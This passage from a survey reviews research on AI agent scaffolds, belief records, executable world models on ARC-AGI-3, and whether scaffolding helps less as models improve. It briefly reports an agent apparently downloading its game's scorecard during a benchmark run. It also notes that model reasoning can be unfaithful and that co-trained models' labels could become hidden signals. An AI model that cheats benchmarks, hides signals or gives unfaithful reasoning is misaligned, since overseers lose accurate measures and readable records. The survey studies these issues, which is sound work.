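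A model that recovers from an error in the text may have ignored the text or noticed the mistake. Jia and Mu tried to separate the two, but the share of recoveries counted as ignoring the text varied enormously with the judge's instructions. The evidence is clearer on harder tasks, where the models often did depend on what was written. This fits the research that *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews, in which reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to reach the answer. When the model doesn't need it, it can keep writing as if it were still working out the answer long after settling on one. An operator can therefore expect to learn more from the reasoning behind a difficult plan than from the reasoning behind a simple choice.

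### Making the record matter

A scaffold can close some of the shortcuts by hiding information from the part that chooses the action. Agent-BRACE and *ABBEL* give the policy a written belief instead of the history. *Meta-Cognitive Memory Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that whatever the memory leaves out can no longer influence the action. Chattopadhayay and Halder point out that a model with the full history could work out the right belief, but nothing makes it do so. Hiding the history does no harm if the belief is correct, but it makes an error in the belief harder to recover from.

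This is good evidence that the past affects the action only through the record, but other information can still affect the action without being in the record. Agent-BRACE's policy also sees the latest observation. In the key game, such a policy could read "B" and open door B while the table still favoured room A. The model's weights also affect the action, and no scaffold can hide what they contain. If the record lists a cookbook's location as "unknown", the model may still head for the kitchen because it learned in training that cookbooks are usually there.

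The words in the record may also stop meaning what a reader thinks they mean. Singh and colleagues trained the belief model and the policy together, so a label such as "possible" could become a signal between the two models, though their score for correct claims should limit this. *ABBEL* tells the model to leave future actions out of its beliefs, which helps keep the record about the world.

Forcing an agent to use a record doesn't make the record readable, either. *LAMB* (2026) replaces the history with a fixed-size belief that holds several weighted hypotheses, but passes it to the policy as 12 strings of numbers instead of words. The policy also sees the current observation, as in Agent-BRACE, but it gets information about the past only from these numbers, and a person reading them would learn almost nothing.

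With any design, an operator can still check whether the record affects what the agent does by changing the record. The Belief-State Engine passed this kind of test, since GPT-4o stopped winning when the belief was fixed at 50:50.

The most reliable way to make an agent's actions follow its record is to let code choose them. Code that compared Haiku's two numbers would have raised every time the rule required it. This only works when someone can write the rule, which isn't possible for most open-ended tasks. Without such a rule, a scaffold can still check each proposed action against the record before carrying it out. If its map had marked the walls, the scaffold could have stopped gpt-oss-20b from walking into them, regardless of why the model proposed those moves.

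A scaffold should enforce plans less strictly. Blocking every step outside the plan would have stopped a lot of harmless work in the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied. But only 1,148 of the 355,942 actions looked like commands that are hard to undo, such as recursive deletions. Requiring a person's approval for those alone would interrupt the agent about once every 310 actions, and it wouldn't depend on what the agent said it was about to do.

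## Does a required world model still help a strong coding agent?

A coding agent can write a simulator of its environment whenever one would be useful. An engineer can also require the agent to write one, test it and keep it up to date. This uses time and tokens that could have gone into the task, so the requirement may stop helping once the agent can decide when a simulator is worth building.

Most of the evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but gets no instructions. It has to find out what the actions do, what the goal is and what changes when a later level adds something new. The games are deterministic, but the grid may leave out part of the state, such as a counter.

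The official score, *Relative Human Action Efficiency*, compares the agent's actions with those of people playing for the first time. Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati (2026), in *Tycho*, set out the formula. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the agent completes it in a actions, the agent earns

100 × (h / a)², up to a maximum of 115

and it earns nothing for a level it doesn't complete. Later levels count for more. Suppose a game has three levels with baselines of 20, 30 and 40 actions. An agent that completes the first in 20 actions, completes the second in 60 and fails the third earns 100, 25 and 0, and its score for the game is

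(1 × 100 + 2 × 25 + 3 × 0) / 6 = 25

A game's score also can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, which is 50 here. Because the ratio is squared, an agent that takes twice as many actions as a person gets only a quarter of the points. But computation doesn't count as an action, so an agent can try a thousand plans in a simulator without lowering its score. If requiring a world model helps at all, it should help under this scoring.

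### An agent that had to model the game

*Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) describes a scaffold built around Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The scaffold starts each game with near-empty templates for three Python programs, which Codex has to fill in as it plays. One program predicts how an action changes the state, another converts between the state and the picture on the screen, and the third is a planner that looks for a winning sequence of moves.

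After every change to the model, Codex is supposed to run a verifier that replays all the past moves and compares each predicted picture with the recorded one. When Codex acts on a plan, another program can make each move in both the model and the game, and stop as soon as the results differ. The scaffold also repeatedly prompts Codex to simplify the model by replacing special cases with shared rules, because many models fit a short history and a simple one is more likely to hold on the next level.

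The agent completed 15 of the 25 public games with GPT-5.5, scoring 58.1% on average, and eight with GPT-5.4, scoring 41.3%. The results were very uneven. Rodionov suspects that the agent sometimes committed too early to a wrong model and kept refining it instead of considering another. Replaying the past only partly protects against this, because a wrong model can fit everything that has happened so far.

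### Removing the requirements one at a time

The May agent combined a simulator, simplification and checking, so its score couldn't show which of them mattered. Rodionov's *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), published in July, compared four simpler agents that add these requirements in steps:

- *Text*: the agent keeps a written description of how the game works.
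- *Code*: it also keeps a Python model and a planner, organised however it likes.
- *Simplification*: the scaffold also prompts it to simplify the model and planner.
- *Checking*: it also gets fixed templates and verifier programs, and its model must reproduce every recorded picture exactly.

All four agents could write and run Python. The text agent could make a quick script to test an idea, but it didn't have to maintain a simulator. Each agent played the 25 public games once with each of two models at two levels of reasoning effort. The table gives the average score, with the numbers of unfinished games and levels in brackets:

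| Agent | GPT-5.4, high | GPT-5.4, extra high | GPT-5.5, high | GPT-5.5, extra high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 34.16 (19 / 85) | 40.67 (18 / 71) | 58.85 (13 / 36) | 72.51 (6 / 17) |
| Code | 33.54 (17 / 92) | 44.72 (16 / 73) | 51.16 (13 / 53) | 69.70 (9 / 17) |
| Simplification | 30.60 (20 / 88) | 53.10 (14 / 59) | 58.35 (11 / 34) | 73.09 (6 / 14) |
| Checking | 39.16 (18 / 78) | 53.72 (13 / 45) | 65.64 (7 / 22) | 74.78 (5 / 12) |

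Requiring code on its own lowered the score in three of the four settings, by as much as 7.7 points. Adding simplification raised the score in every setting except the weakest, where the agent may have been reorganising a model it hadn't yet got right. The checking agent scored highest in every setting, beating text by 5.0, 13.1, 6.8 and 2.3 points, in order from the weakest setting to the strongest.

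These differences are much smaller than the effect of a better model with more time to think. The text agent's score rose from 34.2 in the weakest setting to 72.5 in the strongest, far above the checking agent's score with GPT-5.4.

The checking agent also used 1.8 to 3.3 times as many tokens as the text agent, after weighting each kind of token by its price. More reasoning was a much better use of tokens. With GPT-5.5, the text agent at extra-high effort scored 72.5 using 68 million weighted tokens, while the checking agent at high effort scored 65.6 using 205 million.

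Each agent played each game only once per setting, so one bad game can noticeably shift an average. With GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort, the checking agent scored 4.8 on a game where it scored between 48 and 100 in the other three settings. A score in that range would have added 1.7 to 3.8 points to its average, about the size of its lead over text.

It's also unclear why the checking agent did better. It got the templates, the verifier programs and the demand for exact pictures together, so the templates alone might have helped. Rodionov also didn't test checking without simplification.

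### The text agent catches up on completion

Rodionov then ran slightly updated versions of the text and checking agents with a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Agent and effort | Score | Unfinished levels | Actions | Weighted tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, extra high | 92.34 | 5 | – | 32 million |
| Checking, extra high | 98.97 | 0 | 8,347 | 91 million |
| Text, maximum | 95.97 | 0 | 10,111 | 31 million |
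| Checking, maximum | 98.77 | 0 | 7,758 | 103 million |

At maximum effort, the text agent completed all 183 levels with 41% fewer actions than the human baseline of 17,135. So this model could finish the public games efficiently without a required simulator, simplification or replay checks.

Checking still scored higher than text in all six matched comparisons across the two experiments. If each comparison were a coin toss, that would happen only once in 64 times, so the advantage is probably real. By the end, however, the advantage was only that checking took 23% fewer actions, and it used 3.4 times as many tokens. An operator would want that trade-off if each action were slow, expensive or hard to undo, but probably not otherwise.

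GPT-5.6 Sol came out after the public games, so its training data may have included material about them. Rodionov hid the benchmark's name and blocked general web access. In an earlier, less secure set-up, one agent had apparently downloaded a scorecard for the game it was playing.

### An instruction to stop and report

All the agents in the July study had a scaffold designed for ARC-AGI-3. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, October 2026) tests one Codex agent, unchanged, on ARC-AGI-3, on text labyrinths called AGI Maze, and on Terminal-Bench, a set of practical command-line tasks. Its scaffold consists of general tools, a description of the current environment, and a script that prompts Codex to continue if it stops too soon.

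The two agents in the study differ in one instruction. The baseline agent must continue until it has finished the task. The other may continue only while it can proceed confidently, and if it meets a problem or ambiguity, it must "stop and report it back to me before taking further action". Nobody reads the report, and a script replies with a fixed message that reminds Codex of its goal and suggests rereading the description if necessary. The baseline agent gets the same message whenever it stops.

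Rodionov also tested two agents with scaffolding specific to ARC-AGI-3. One adds a scripted reset to the stop-and-report agent. The other is the July text agent, with minor updates. These are the average scores, with millions of weighted tokens in brackets:

| Model and effort | Baseline | Stop and report | Stop and report, scripted reset | July text agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.6 (9.4) | 34.9 (14.2) | 45.9 (42.2) | 53.2 (64.1) |
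| GPT-5.5, extra high | 50.5 (16.1) | 52.4 (20.2) | 61.4 (45.5) | 71.1 (63.6) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 70.8 (16.3) | 77.3 (16.6) | 84.6 (18.4) | 92.2 (27.0) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 89.6 (15.3) | 91.0 (18.0) | 93.3 (18.9) | 97.9 (26.3) |

The instruction raised scores on ARC-AGI-3 by 1.4 to 7.3 points. It also raised the score in seven of eight comparisons on AGI Maze, a benchmark that wasn't used to choose the instruction. On Terminal-Bench, it raised some scores and lowered others, all by small amounts. Nearly all of these averages come from three complete runs, so they are steadier than the July results.

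### Having a rule and using it

A player who loses an ARC-AGI-3 level has to send a reset command to try again, and the reset counts as an action. Every agent's description already explains this and advises against resetting at any other time. The prompt forbade Codex to reset, and the script sent the command after each loss. This gave the agent no new information, but it closed between 34% and 60% of the gap between the stop-and-report agent and the July text agent.

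Missing facts also seem to explain little of the rest of the gap. The July agent sorts its observations by level and attempt and has to keep a written account of the game. The general agent had the same observations and explicit permission to reorganise them, but had to think of doing so itself. This resembles the belief-action gap, in which gpt-oss-20b could correctly report that a wall blocked its way and still walk into it.

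Extra experience didn't reliably help either. On AGI Maze, Rodionov had the agents solve seven practice labyrinths, with the map visible, before a final one. The practice lowered GPT-5.5's scores on the final labyrinth by 2.4 to 8.5 points. It raised GPT-5.6 Sol's by just over two points at extra-high effort and had mixed effects at maximum effort.

These scaffolds may instead help simply because they make the agent think more. An agent that stops to describe a problem before starting again does extra reasoning where it is unsure. The scripted reset also makes Codex hand back control after every loss, so it changes more than who sends the reset command. With GPT-5.5 at high effort, adding the reset tripled token use. In every row of the table, the agents with higher scores also used more tokens.

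But the total amount of thinking can't easily explain the whole gain. With GPT-5.6 Sol at extra-high effort, the stop-and-report instruction added 6.5 points while using only 2% more tokens. With GPT-5.5 at the same effort, it added 1.9 points while using 25% more. Some of the extra token use may also be a result of success, because an agent that reaches more levels has more of the game to play. One way to test whether the amount of thinking explains the gain would be to interrupt the baseline agent at random, with the same reminder, until it had used as many tokens as the stop-and-report agent. Rodionov didn't run this test and leaves the question open.

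### OPINE-World: deciding what to try next

A world model can also help an agent choose which experiments to run. *OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) describes an agent that keeps three records of a game. It writes tentative ideas in plain English, puts rules precise enough to run in a Python program, and keeps a table that counts the outcomes of each action it has tried on each type of object. In a deterministic game, if the same click sometimes changes a tile and sometimes doesn't, the agent must be overlooking something that affects the result.

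The agent turns these counts into a priority for further testing:

priority = 1 − (count of the most common outcome) / (number of tries + 1)

An interaction that the agent has tried once gets a priority of 1 − 1/2 = 0.50. After six tries with the same result, the priority falls to 1 − 6/7 = 0.14. If the six tries split evenly between two results, it is 1 − 3/7 = 0.57. These priorities steer the agent towards interactions that are new or have given inconsistent results.

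With Claude Opus 4.8, OPINE-World scored 78.4 on the public games and completed 20 of them. Without the table of counts, it scored 58.2 and completed 12. On the domains WorldCoder was built for, OPINE-World also solved puzzles on which WorldCoder's planner ran out of time.

Courtis and colleagues attribute the drop to poorer exploration rather than poorer modelling. In the nine games where the two versions completed different numbers of levels, the full agent saw 920 distinct effects and the reduced agent saw 449. Both correctly modelled nearly everything they saw. But the full agent completed 60 levels of those games and the reduced agent 27, which is about 15 effects per completed level for the full agent and 17 for the reduced one. The full agent may therefore have seen more because it got further. The agents' repetition is better evidence of a difference in exploration. Repeated sequences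 made up 14.4% of the reduced agent's actions and 6.0% of the full agent's, although being stuck on a level would also encourage repetition.

### Tycho: deciding when to use a model

Tycho makes the world model optional and varies who maintains it. Lehmann and colleagues ran four versions with Opus 4.8. In the first, the agent has no world-model tools. In the second, it may write a world model itself. In the third, it can ask a separate builder agent for one. In the fourth, the system calls the builder automatically, mainly when the world model fails a replay check.

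| Version | Score | Levels completed | Next picture predicted correctly | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No world model | 79.1 | 157 | – | $6,110 |
| Agent may write a model | 85.4 | 162 | 13.9% | $7,660 |
| Builder on request | 88.5 | 166 | 16.2% | $6,510 |
| Automatic repair | 83.1 | 162 | 88.1% | $9,020 |

The automatic-repair version built by far the most accurate simulators but did not play best. One reason is that a simulator can predict every movement correctly without including the goal. In one game, the builder-on-request version accurately modeled a gripper and some blocks but had not worked out which arrangement would win. It guessed several goals, planned how to reach each one, and took 314 actions without completing a level. Each version played each game only once, and the only result that held up clearly across different mixes of games was that builder-on-request did better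 than the version with no world model.

Most of Tycho's gain over ARC Prize's standard scaffold came without requiring a world model. On the same public games, Opus 4.8 scored 4.8 with the standard scaffold and 79.1 with Tycho without a world model, which accounts for about 74 of the 84 points that Tycho added. This version of Tycho still gives the agent Python and a searchable record of everything that has happened. It also matched the full OPINE-World, which scored 78.4, though Tycho ran the model at higher effort and with different limits.

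Lehmann and colleagues later repeated the comparison with four newer models, an improved scaffold and three runs of each version. Every version now averaged at least 98.7, so only actions and cost could separate them:

| Model | Actions, no world model | Actions, automatic repair | Cost, no world model | Cost, automatic repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 7,047 | 6,516 | $26 | $164 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 7,014 | 6,277 | $49 | $335 |
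| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8,301 | 7,050 | $142 | $460 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 7,306 | 6,791 | $164 | $449 |

The GPT models chose to use Tycho's modelling tools, and did about as well when the world model was optional as they did with automatic repair. GPT-6.2 Sol took 6,623 actions and cost $35 when it could write its own world model. The Claude models almost never chose to use the tools, calling the builder once in twelve runs. One of them, Fable 5.2, took 12% to 14% fewer actions with automatic repair than with any other version, but at more than three times the cost.

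### Official results on unpublished games

ARC Prize keeps a semi-private set of games for its own tests, which reduces the worry about training data. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports ARC Prize's results from September 2026 with two scaffolds. As ARC Prize describes them, neither supplies a simulator. The Standard scaffold carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning between requests, in a form outsiders can't read, and condenses long conversations.

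At high effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 54.8% with the Standard scaffold and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, at less than half the cost. Even at maximum effort, the Standard scaffold reached only 62.7%. OpenAI had found the same weakness with the previous generation. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that retaining GPT-5.6's reasoning and condensing its history was enough to triple its scores. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with a provider adapter by December. The best entry in the separate ARC-AGI-3 competition, an open-source system from Tufa Labs that can run offline, scored 72.56%.

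For the strongest models, then, keeping their own earlier reasoning made a far bigger difference than any required simulator did in Rodionov's or Tycho's experiments. They still modelled the games. ARC Prize observed, for example, that GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the game state and planning moves.

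## Does the benefit of scaffolding shrink as models improve?

On ARC-AGI-3, requiring a simulator helped less as models improved, and for the strongest models the only remaining benefit was that they used fewer actions. Many researchers expect the benefit of most scaffolding to shrink in the same way. They often cite *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by the reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton.

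### Sutton's argument and the reply

Sutton found a recurring pattern in 70 years of AI research. Researchers built their own understanding of a problem into programs, which helped for a while, until more general methods that could use more computation overtook these programs. In chess, programs that relied on massive search beat programs modelled on how people understand the game. In speech recognition and computer vision, methods that learned from data replaced hand-designed descriptions of words, sounds, edges and shapes. Sutton argued that computation keeps getting cheaper, while built-in knowledge improves only when people add more of it and can make a program harder to scale.

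If the argument holds for agents, a scaffold that makes a model plan, then act, then review will help a weak model but eventually hold back a strong one.

The usual reply to applying Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" to scaffolds is that much of a scaffold isn't knowledge about the task. Sutton named search and learning as the two methods that keep improving with more computation, and a scaffold that collects several answers and tests each one is doing a search. A Python interpreter contains no knowledge about the task either. So the essay counts against an instruction such as "always make a four-step plan", but not against a loop that runs the tests and returns the errors. Most scaffolds contain both, so the essay can't be used to predict how the benefit of a whole scaffold will change.

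### Repairing wrong answers and spoiling right ones

Some simple arithmetic shows why the benefit might shrink. Suppose a model on its own gets a share *p* of its tasks right. A scaffold repairs a share *f* of the wrong answers and spoils a share *b* of the right ones. The change in accuracy is

gain = f(1 − p) − bp

Here is the result for an imaginary scaffold that repairs 30% of wrong answers and spoils 3% of right ones:

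| Accuracy without the scaffold | Repaired | Spoiled | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 18.0 points | 1.2 points | +16.8 points |
| 90% | 3.0 points | 2.7 points | +0.3 points |
| 95% | 1.5 points | 2.9 points | −1.4 points |

The scaffold works equally well in every row, but it stops being useful at about 91% accuracy, where it spoils as many right answers as it repairs wrong ones. However, people tend to give better models harder work. If new tasks bring the model's accuracy back down to 40%, the same scaffold adds 17 points again.

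Scaffolding can make a model's work worse. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, describes a run in which Claude Opus 4.5, working in Anthropic's Claude Code scaffold, made a four-step plan and realised only at the last step that its solution wasn't very good. It submitted the solution instead of trying another approach. METR's tester suspected that the model was too keen to tick items off its list.

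The scaffold that had Claude Sonnet 4.6 retry doubtful answers behaved much like the imaginary one, with a large gain on hard coding problems and a slight loss on easy ones. An *f* of 0.47 and a *b* of 0.03 would produce both results, but some pair of values would fit nearly any two results.

The weak point of this arithmetic is that it keeps *f* and *b* fixed. A stronger model might make better use of a scaffold, which would raise *f*, or its few remaining errors might be ones that no scaffold can repair. On ARC-AGI-3, the lead of Rodionov's specialised text agent over the general baseline fell from 25.6 points in the weakest setting to 8.3 in the strongest, but as a share of the points that the baseline had missed, it rose from 35% to 80%.

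### A failed prediction on GAIA

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested a preregistered prediction that stronger models are less sensitive to their scaffolds. GAIA is a set of questions that may require a general assistant to browse the web, read files and reason over several steps. The study used 53 easier questions (Level 1) and 86 harder ones (Level 2), with three attempts at each.

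Five models answered them in three scaffolds. One was ReAct's loop of thoughts and actions. In another, a planner divides up the task, an actor carries out the parts and a rater reviews progress. In the last, the model writes a plan without tools and then carries it out from a fresh prompt. The table gives the gap between each model's best and worst scaffold, in percentage points, leaving out runs that a software fault had spoiled:

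| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

On the easier questions, the gap shrank as the Claude models got stronger, as Starace had predicted. It didn't shrink on the harder ones, where Opus, the strongest Claude model, had the largest gap. Opus got 56% of them right with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater.

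The difference between Opus's results on the two levels fits the repair arithmetic, since ReAct had already brought Opus to 83% on Level 1. But the arithmetic doesn't explain why the same change of scaffold on Level 2 added 28 points for Opus and only 19 for Haiku, which presumably had more errors to repair. Opus may have been better at following the planner-actor-rater procedure. Haiku did struggle with some of the structure, since its accuracy on Level 1 fell to 22.6% when it had to plan first. GPT-5.5 was also a leading model, but the choice of scaffold hardly affected its results. Starace concludes that a model's family mattered more than its strength.

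It isn't clear that planning caused the improvement, though, because the tools also differed. The ReAct loop had a web browser, while both planning scaffolds had web search and a text editor. The two planning scaffolds helped Opus by about the same amount, as we would expect if the tools were responsible.

Starace also turned off the models' built-in reasoning in every run to control costs. A scaffold that prompts the model to plan may then supply thinking that the model would normally do itself. Turning off reasoning can also change how scaffolds compare. When Liu and Han (2026) did so in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, with a small Qwen model working on 45 hard coding tasks, the model's score fell 11 points in the simplest scaffold and rose 2 and 3 points in two more elaborate ones.

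Starace completed 5,907 of the 6,255 planned runs, and the software fault affected only the Claude models, mostly in the planning scaffolds. Counting the failed runs as wrong answers cuts Opus's gap on Level 2 from 28 points to 14. Excluding them may make the planning scaffolds look better than they were, because the fault occurred when a model fetched a web page and so may have removed some of the harder questions.

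Extra computation probably doesn't explain the gain. On Level 2, the models averaged 22 tool calls per attempt with ReAct, but 9 with the planner, actor and rater, and 6 with the plan written in advance. They also wrote less.

### Swapping one coding scaffold for another

In coding, the choice between well-made scaffolds often has little effect on success. Liu and Han ran seven models in three scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench. Claude Code and OpenCode are full products with special tools, long instructions and automatic shortening of the history. The third scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model little more than a command line. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool definitions with every step, compared with about 800 for mini-SWE-agent.

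Liu and Han also repeated many runs without changing anything, which most earlier comparisons had not done. On the 45 hardest tasks, an exact repeat changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, as did switching scaffolds. Switching models changed 26%. On a larger set of 445 tasks, which four of the models attempted, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points.

Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest of the seven models, solved 36 or 37 of the hardest tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. The fuller products, Claude Code and OpenCode, often didn't help weaker models either, so Opus's similar scores are weak evidence that strong models have outgrown elaborate scaffolds. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which had the lowest scores, solved 13 to 15 tasks in mini-SWE-agent and only 10 or 11 in each of the others.

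A few combinations of model and scaffold produced large differences. On the larger set, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds, probably because OpenCode, unlike Claude Code, did not prompt the model to continue when a response reached the length limit. But with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks, so even a large difference may not carry over to another model.

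Developers often supply a *native* scaffold designed for their own models. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) tests whether this helps by running Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in both their native scaffolds and deepagents, a neutral scaffold that works with many models. Each model tried 80 tasks twice in each scaffold, and the tasks were either private or newer than the models' training data.

| Model | Native | Neutral | Difference | 95% interval |
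|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 48.8% | 50.0% | −1.25 points | −10.0 to +7.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.6% | 54.4% | +1.25 points | −4.4 to +6.9 |

Neither scaffold had a clear advantage on average, but the intervals are wide enough to include a useful one. With Opus, the native scaffold did 9.0 points worse on bugs in existing software and 23.7 points better on programming-contest problems, differences that partly cancelled out in the average. Arjmandi chose this division after seeing the results, and only 19 of the tasks were contest problems, so the pattern needs a fresh test. If the pattern holds, changing the mix of tasks could make the native scaffold look better or worse.

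*HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), which tested models on improving other agents' scaffolds, also found no consistent benefit from native scaffolds. Models did better in their native scaffolds than in OpenCode in 10 of 20 comparisons, and better than in mini-SWE-agent in 6 of 20.

None of these comparisons tests a model without a scaffold. Even mini-SWE-agent lets a model run commands, read the errors and try again, so the results show only how much a more elaborate or better-fitted scaffold adds to that basic loop.

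### Large differences in cost

Scaffolds that solve about the same number of tasks can use very different numbers of tokens. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models in three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro. For a given model, success rates differed by 0 to 8 percentage points between scaffolds. But with Qwen 3.6 Plus, the OpenCode scaffold used 1.15 million tokens per solved task, about 40 times as many as the 28,000 used by Goose.

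The true gap is probably smaller than fortyfold. Goose's figure averages only about 750 tokens per turn, which seems too few for an agent that has to send its instructions and growing history to the model each time. Goose reported a single total, while OpenCode's figure included text it sent repeatedly. Vats and Golev acknowledge that differences in counting may contribute to the gap. Arjmandi had to withdraw an earlier set of cost figures after finding a similar problem, in which the software had counted repeated text twice for one scaffold.

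Liu and Han calculated costs from a single price list for each model and found smaller gaps. The most expensive scaffold cost 3 to 4 times as much as the cheapest with GLM-5.3-Flash, but only 8% more with Opus 5.5 on the hardest tasks. The scaffold that sent the least text per step wasn't always the cheapest, because some models took more steps in it. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent took 141 steps, compared with 104 for Claude Code, and used the most tokens of the three scaffolds.

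### Native and generic scaffolds across 13 models

The best coding evidence for shrinkage comes from a comparison by Ramp, a company that sells business software. Ramp ran 13 models in their native scaffolds and in a generic one that offered only a command line. The blogger micjm (2026), in *Smart models probably don't need their own harness*, compared each model's loss with its score on a general intelligence index from the firm Artificial Analysis. These were the three largest losses and the three smallest:

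| Model | Index | Native | Generic | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 52.4% | 42.6% | −9.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 42 | 70.4% | 60.6% | −9.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 35 | 64.4% | 55.4% | −9.0 |
| Muse Wonder | 41 | 58.6% | 57.8% | −0.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 62 | 73.4% | 73.0% | −0.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 | 67.8% | 71.2% | +3.4 |

Smarter models tended to lose less, but the trend accounted for only 30% of the variation and was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.051). Muse Wonder and GPT-6.1 Terra had almost the same index, yet Terra lost 9 points more. The native scaffolds also differed by developer. The two OpenAI models in the table lost the most and the two Claude models lost the least, which could have little to do with intelligence and instead reflect how OpenAI and Anthropic build their scaffolds or train their models to use them.

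### Weak models with a lot to repair

*Are Harnesses Worth the Cost?* (Jain, 2026) compared a strong model, GPT-6 Sol, with a cheaper one, GPT-6 Luna. Each model built the same small web service ten times with extra scaffolding and ten times without it. The scaffolding consisted of exact specifications, worked examples and tests that the agent could run as it worked. Jain accepted a service only if it passed 178 separate tests that the agent never saw.

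| Model | Accepted without | Accepted with | Cost per run without | Cost per run with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | $0.41 | $2.68 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3 of 10 | 10 of 10 | – | $0.27 |

Sol had no failures to repair, so the scaffolding only made it slower and more expensive. With the scaffolding, Luna became as reliable as Sol, at two-thirds of what Sol cost alone. *Harnesses pay where models vary* (2026), a commentary by an AI agent called Foma, reports that even Luna's rejected services had passed at least 144 of the tests, so the scaffolding had mostly small errors to fix.

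Jain's striking result comes from only one new service with an unusually detailed brief, and the models used little reasoning. Luna received specifications, examples and tests together, so it's unclear whether it needed the feedback or just clearer instructions. Sol scored 10 out of 10 on its own, so the experiment couldn't have detected a benefit for it, though a harder service might have.

*Fragments* (2026), a July post on software developer Martin Fowler's website, reports that attention to scaffolds makes weaker models useful and reduces token use. Jain's experiment, published on the same site in October, supports the claim about weaker models, but the scaffolding increased token use for both models tested.

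In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), strong models wrote scaffolds for weaker ones. The tasks were questions about what people in a story know, believe or want. Each builder model saw 195 sample questions with answers, could write any prompts and code, and tested them on the weaker model. Qian and colleagues then ran the finished scaffold on the full set of 3,900 questions. The best scaffold raised GPT-5.4 mini's average score from 49% to 91% without any training. The gain was smaller for Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was stronger to begin with.

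Most of the improvement came from moving unreliable reasoning into ordinary code, sending each type of question to its own procedure and enforcing the answer format. On one of the four sets of questions, the builders found that fixed rules could produce the answers, so the scaffold replaced the weak model more than it helped the model reason. The remaining errors were concentrated in questions about people's goals and about nested beliefs, such as what Anna thinks Ben thinks.

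Builders that reasoned for longer also wrote better scaffolds, so the benefit of scaffolding may not simply shrink as models improve. Better models may need less scaffolding themselves, but they can also write better scaffolds for other models, especially the cheaper ones that many companies run.

But scaffolding can't always make up for a weak model. In *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026), the model Kimi K3 edited only a weak coding agent's scaffold and raised the agent's score on SWE-bench Verified from 32.9% to 38.0%, but the agent didn't improve on a set of command-line tasks. When Kimi K3 could also change the agent's training, it left the scaffold alone, and the agent reached 51.7%. These are single runs, but the contrast with Qian and colleagues' questions makes sense. A strong model can reduce many questions about a short story to rules, but doing the same for bugs in unfamiliar software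 is much harder.

### Why the studies disagree

Task difficulty explains some of the disagreement. Jain's task was too easy to show any benefit for Sol, and Opus's gap on GAIA was nine times as large on the harder questions as on the easier ones. When a study gives every model the same tasks, the measured benefit will tend to shrink because stronger models have fewer errors left for scaffolding to fix.

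The choice of baseline matters at least as much. Liu and Han describe an earlier comparison in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. A researcher who started from the minimal version could claim a 54-point gain that came mostly from completing the connection. Public leaderboards also mix scaffolds of very different quality. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) examined a leaderboard for command-line tasks on which Gemini 3.1 Pro scored from 59.4% to 80.2% depending on the scaffold, but the teams that submitted the results had chosen and tuned their own systems.

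Exgentic is a more even-handed comparison, and Rodionov describes it as the closest precedent for testing one agent across many environments. Bandel and colleagues ran five agent designs with five models on six benchmarks, without tailoring the designs to any benchmark. Among closed models, the choice of model accounted for more of the variation in overall scores than the choice of design, although the design still mattered for a given model.

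Results also depend on whether a scaffold provides something the model lacks or just organises its thinking. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) tested software that manages what stays in a model's prompt. When the prompt could hold only about 20,000 tokens, the model with the software solved 34 tasks that it otherwise failed, and failed 5 that it otherwise solved. When the prompt could hold about 262,000 tokens, on a different set of tasks, the software gained 11 and lost 13. The model's reasoning ability was the same in both tests, so a scaffold can lose its value just because a technical limit has been lifted. According to Liu and Han's summary of *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), capable models did as well with only a command line as with a larger set of tools, and at lower cost.

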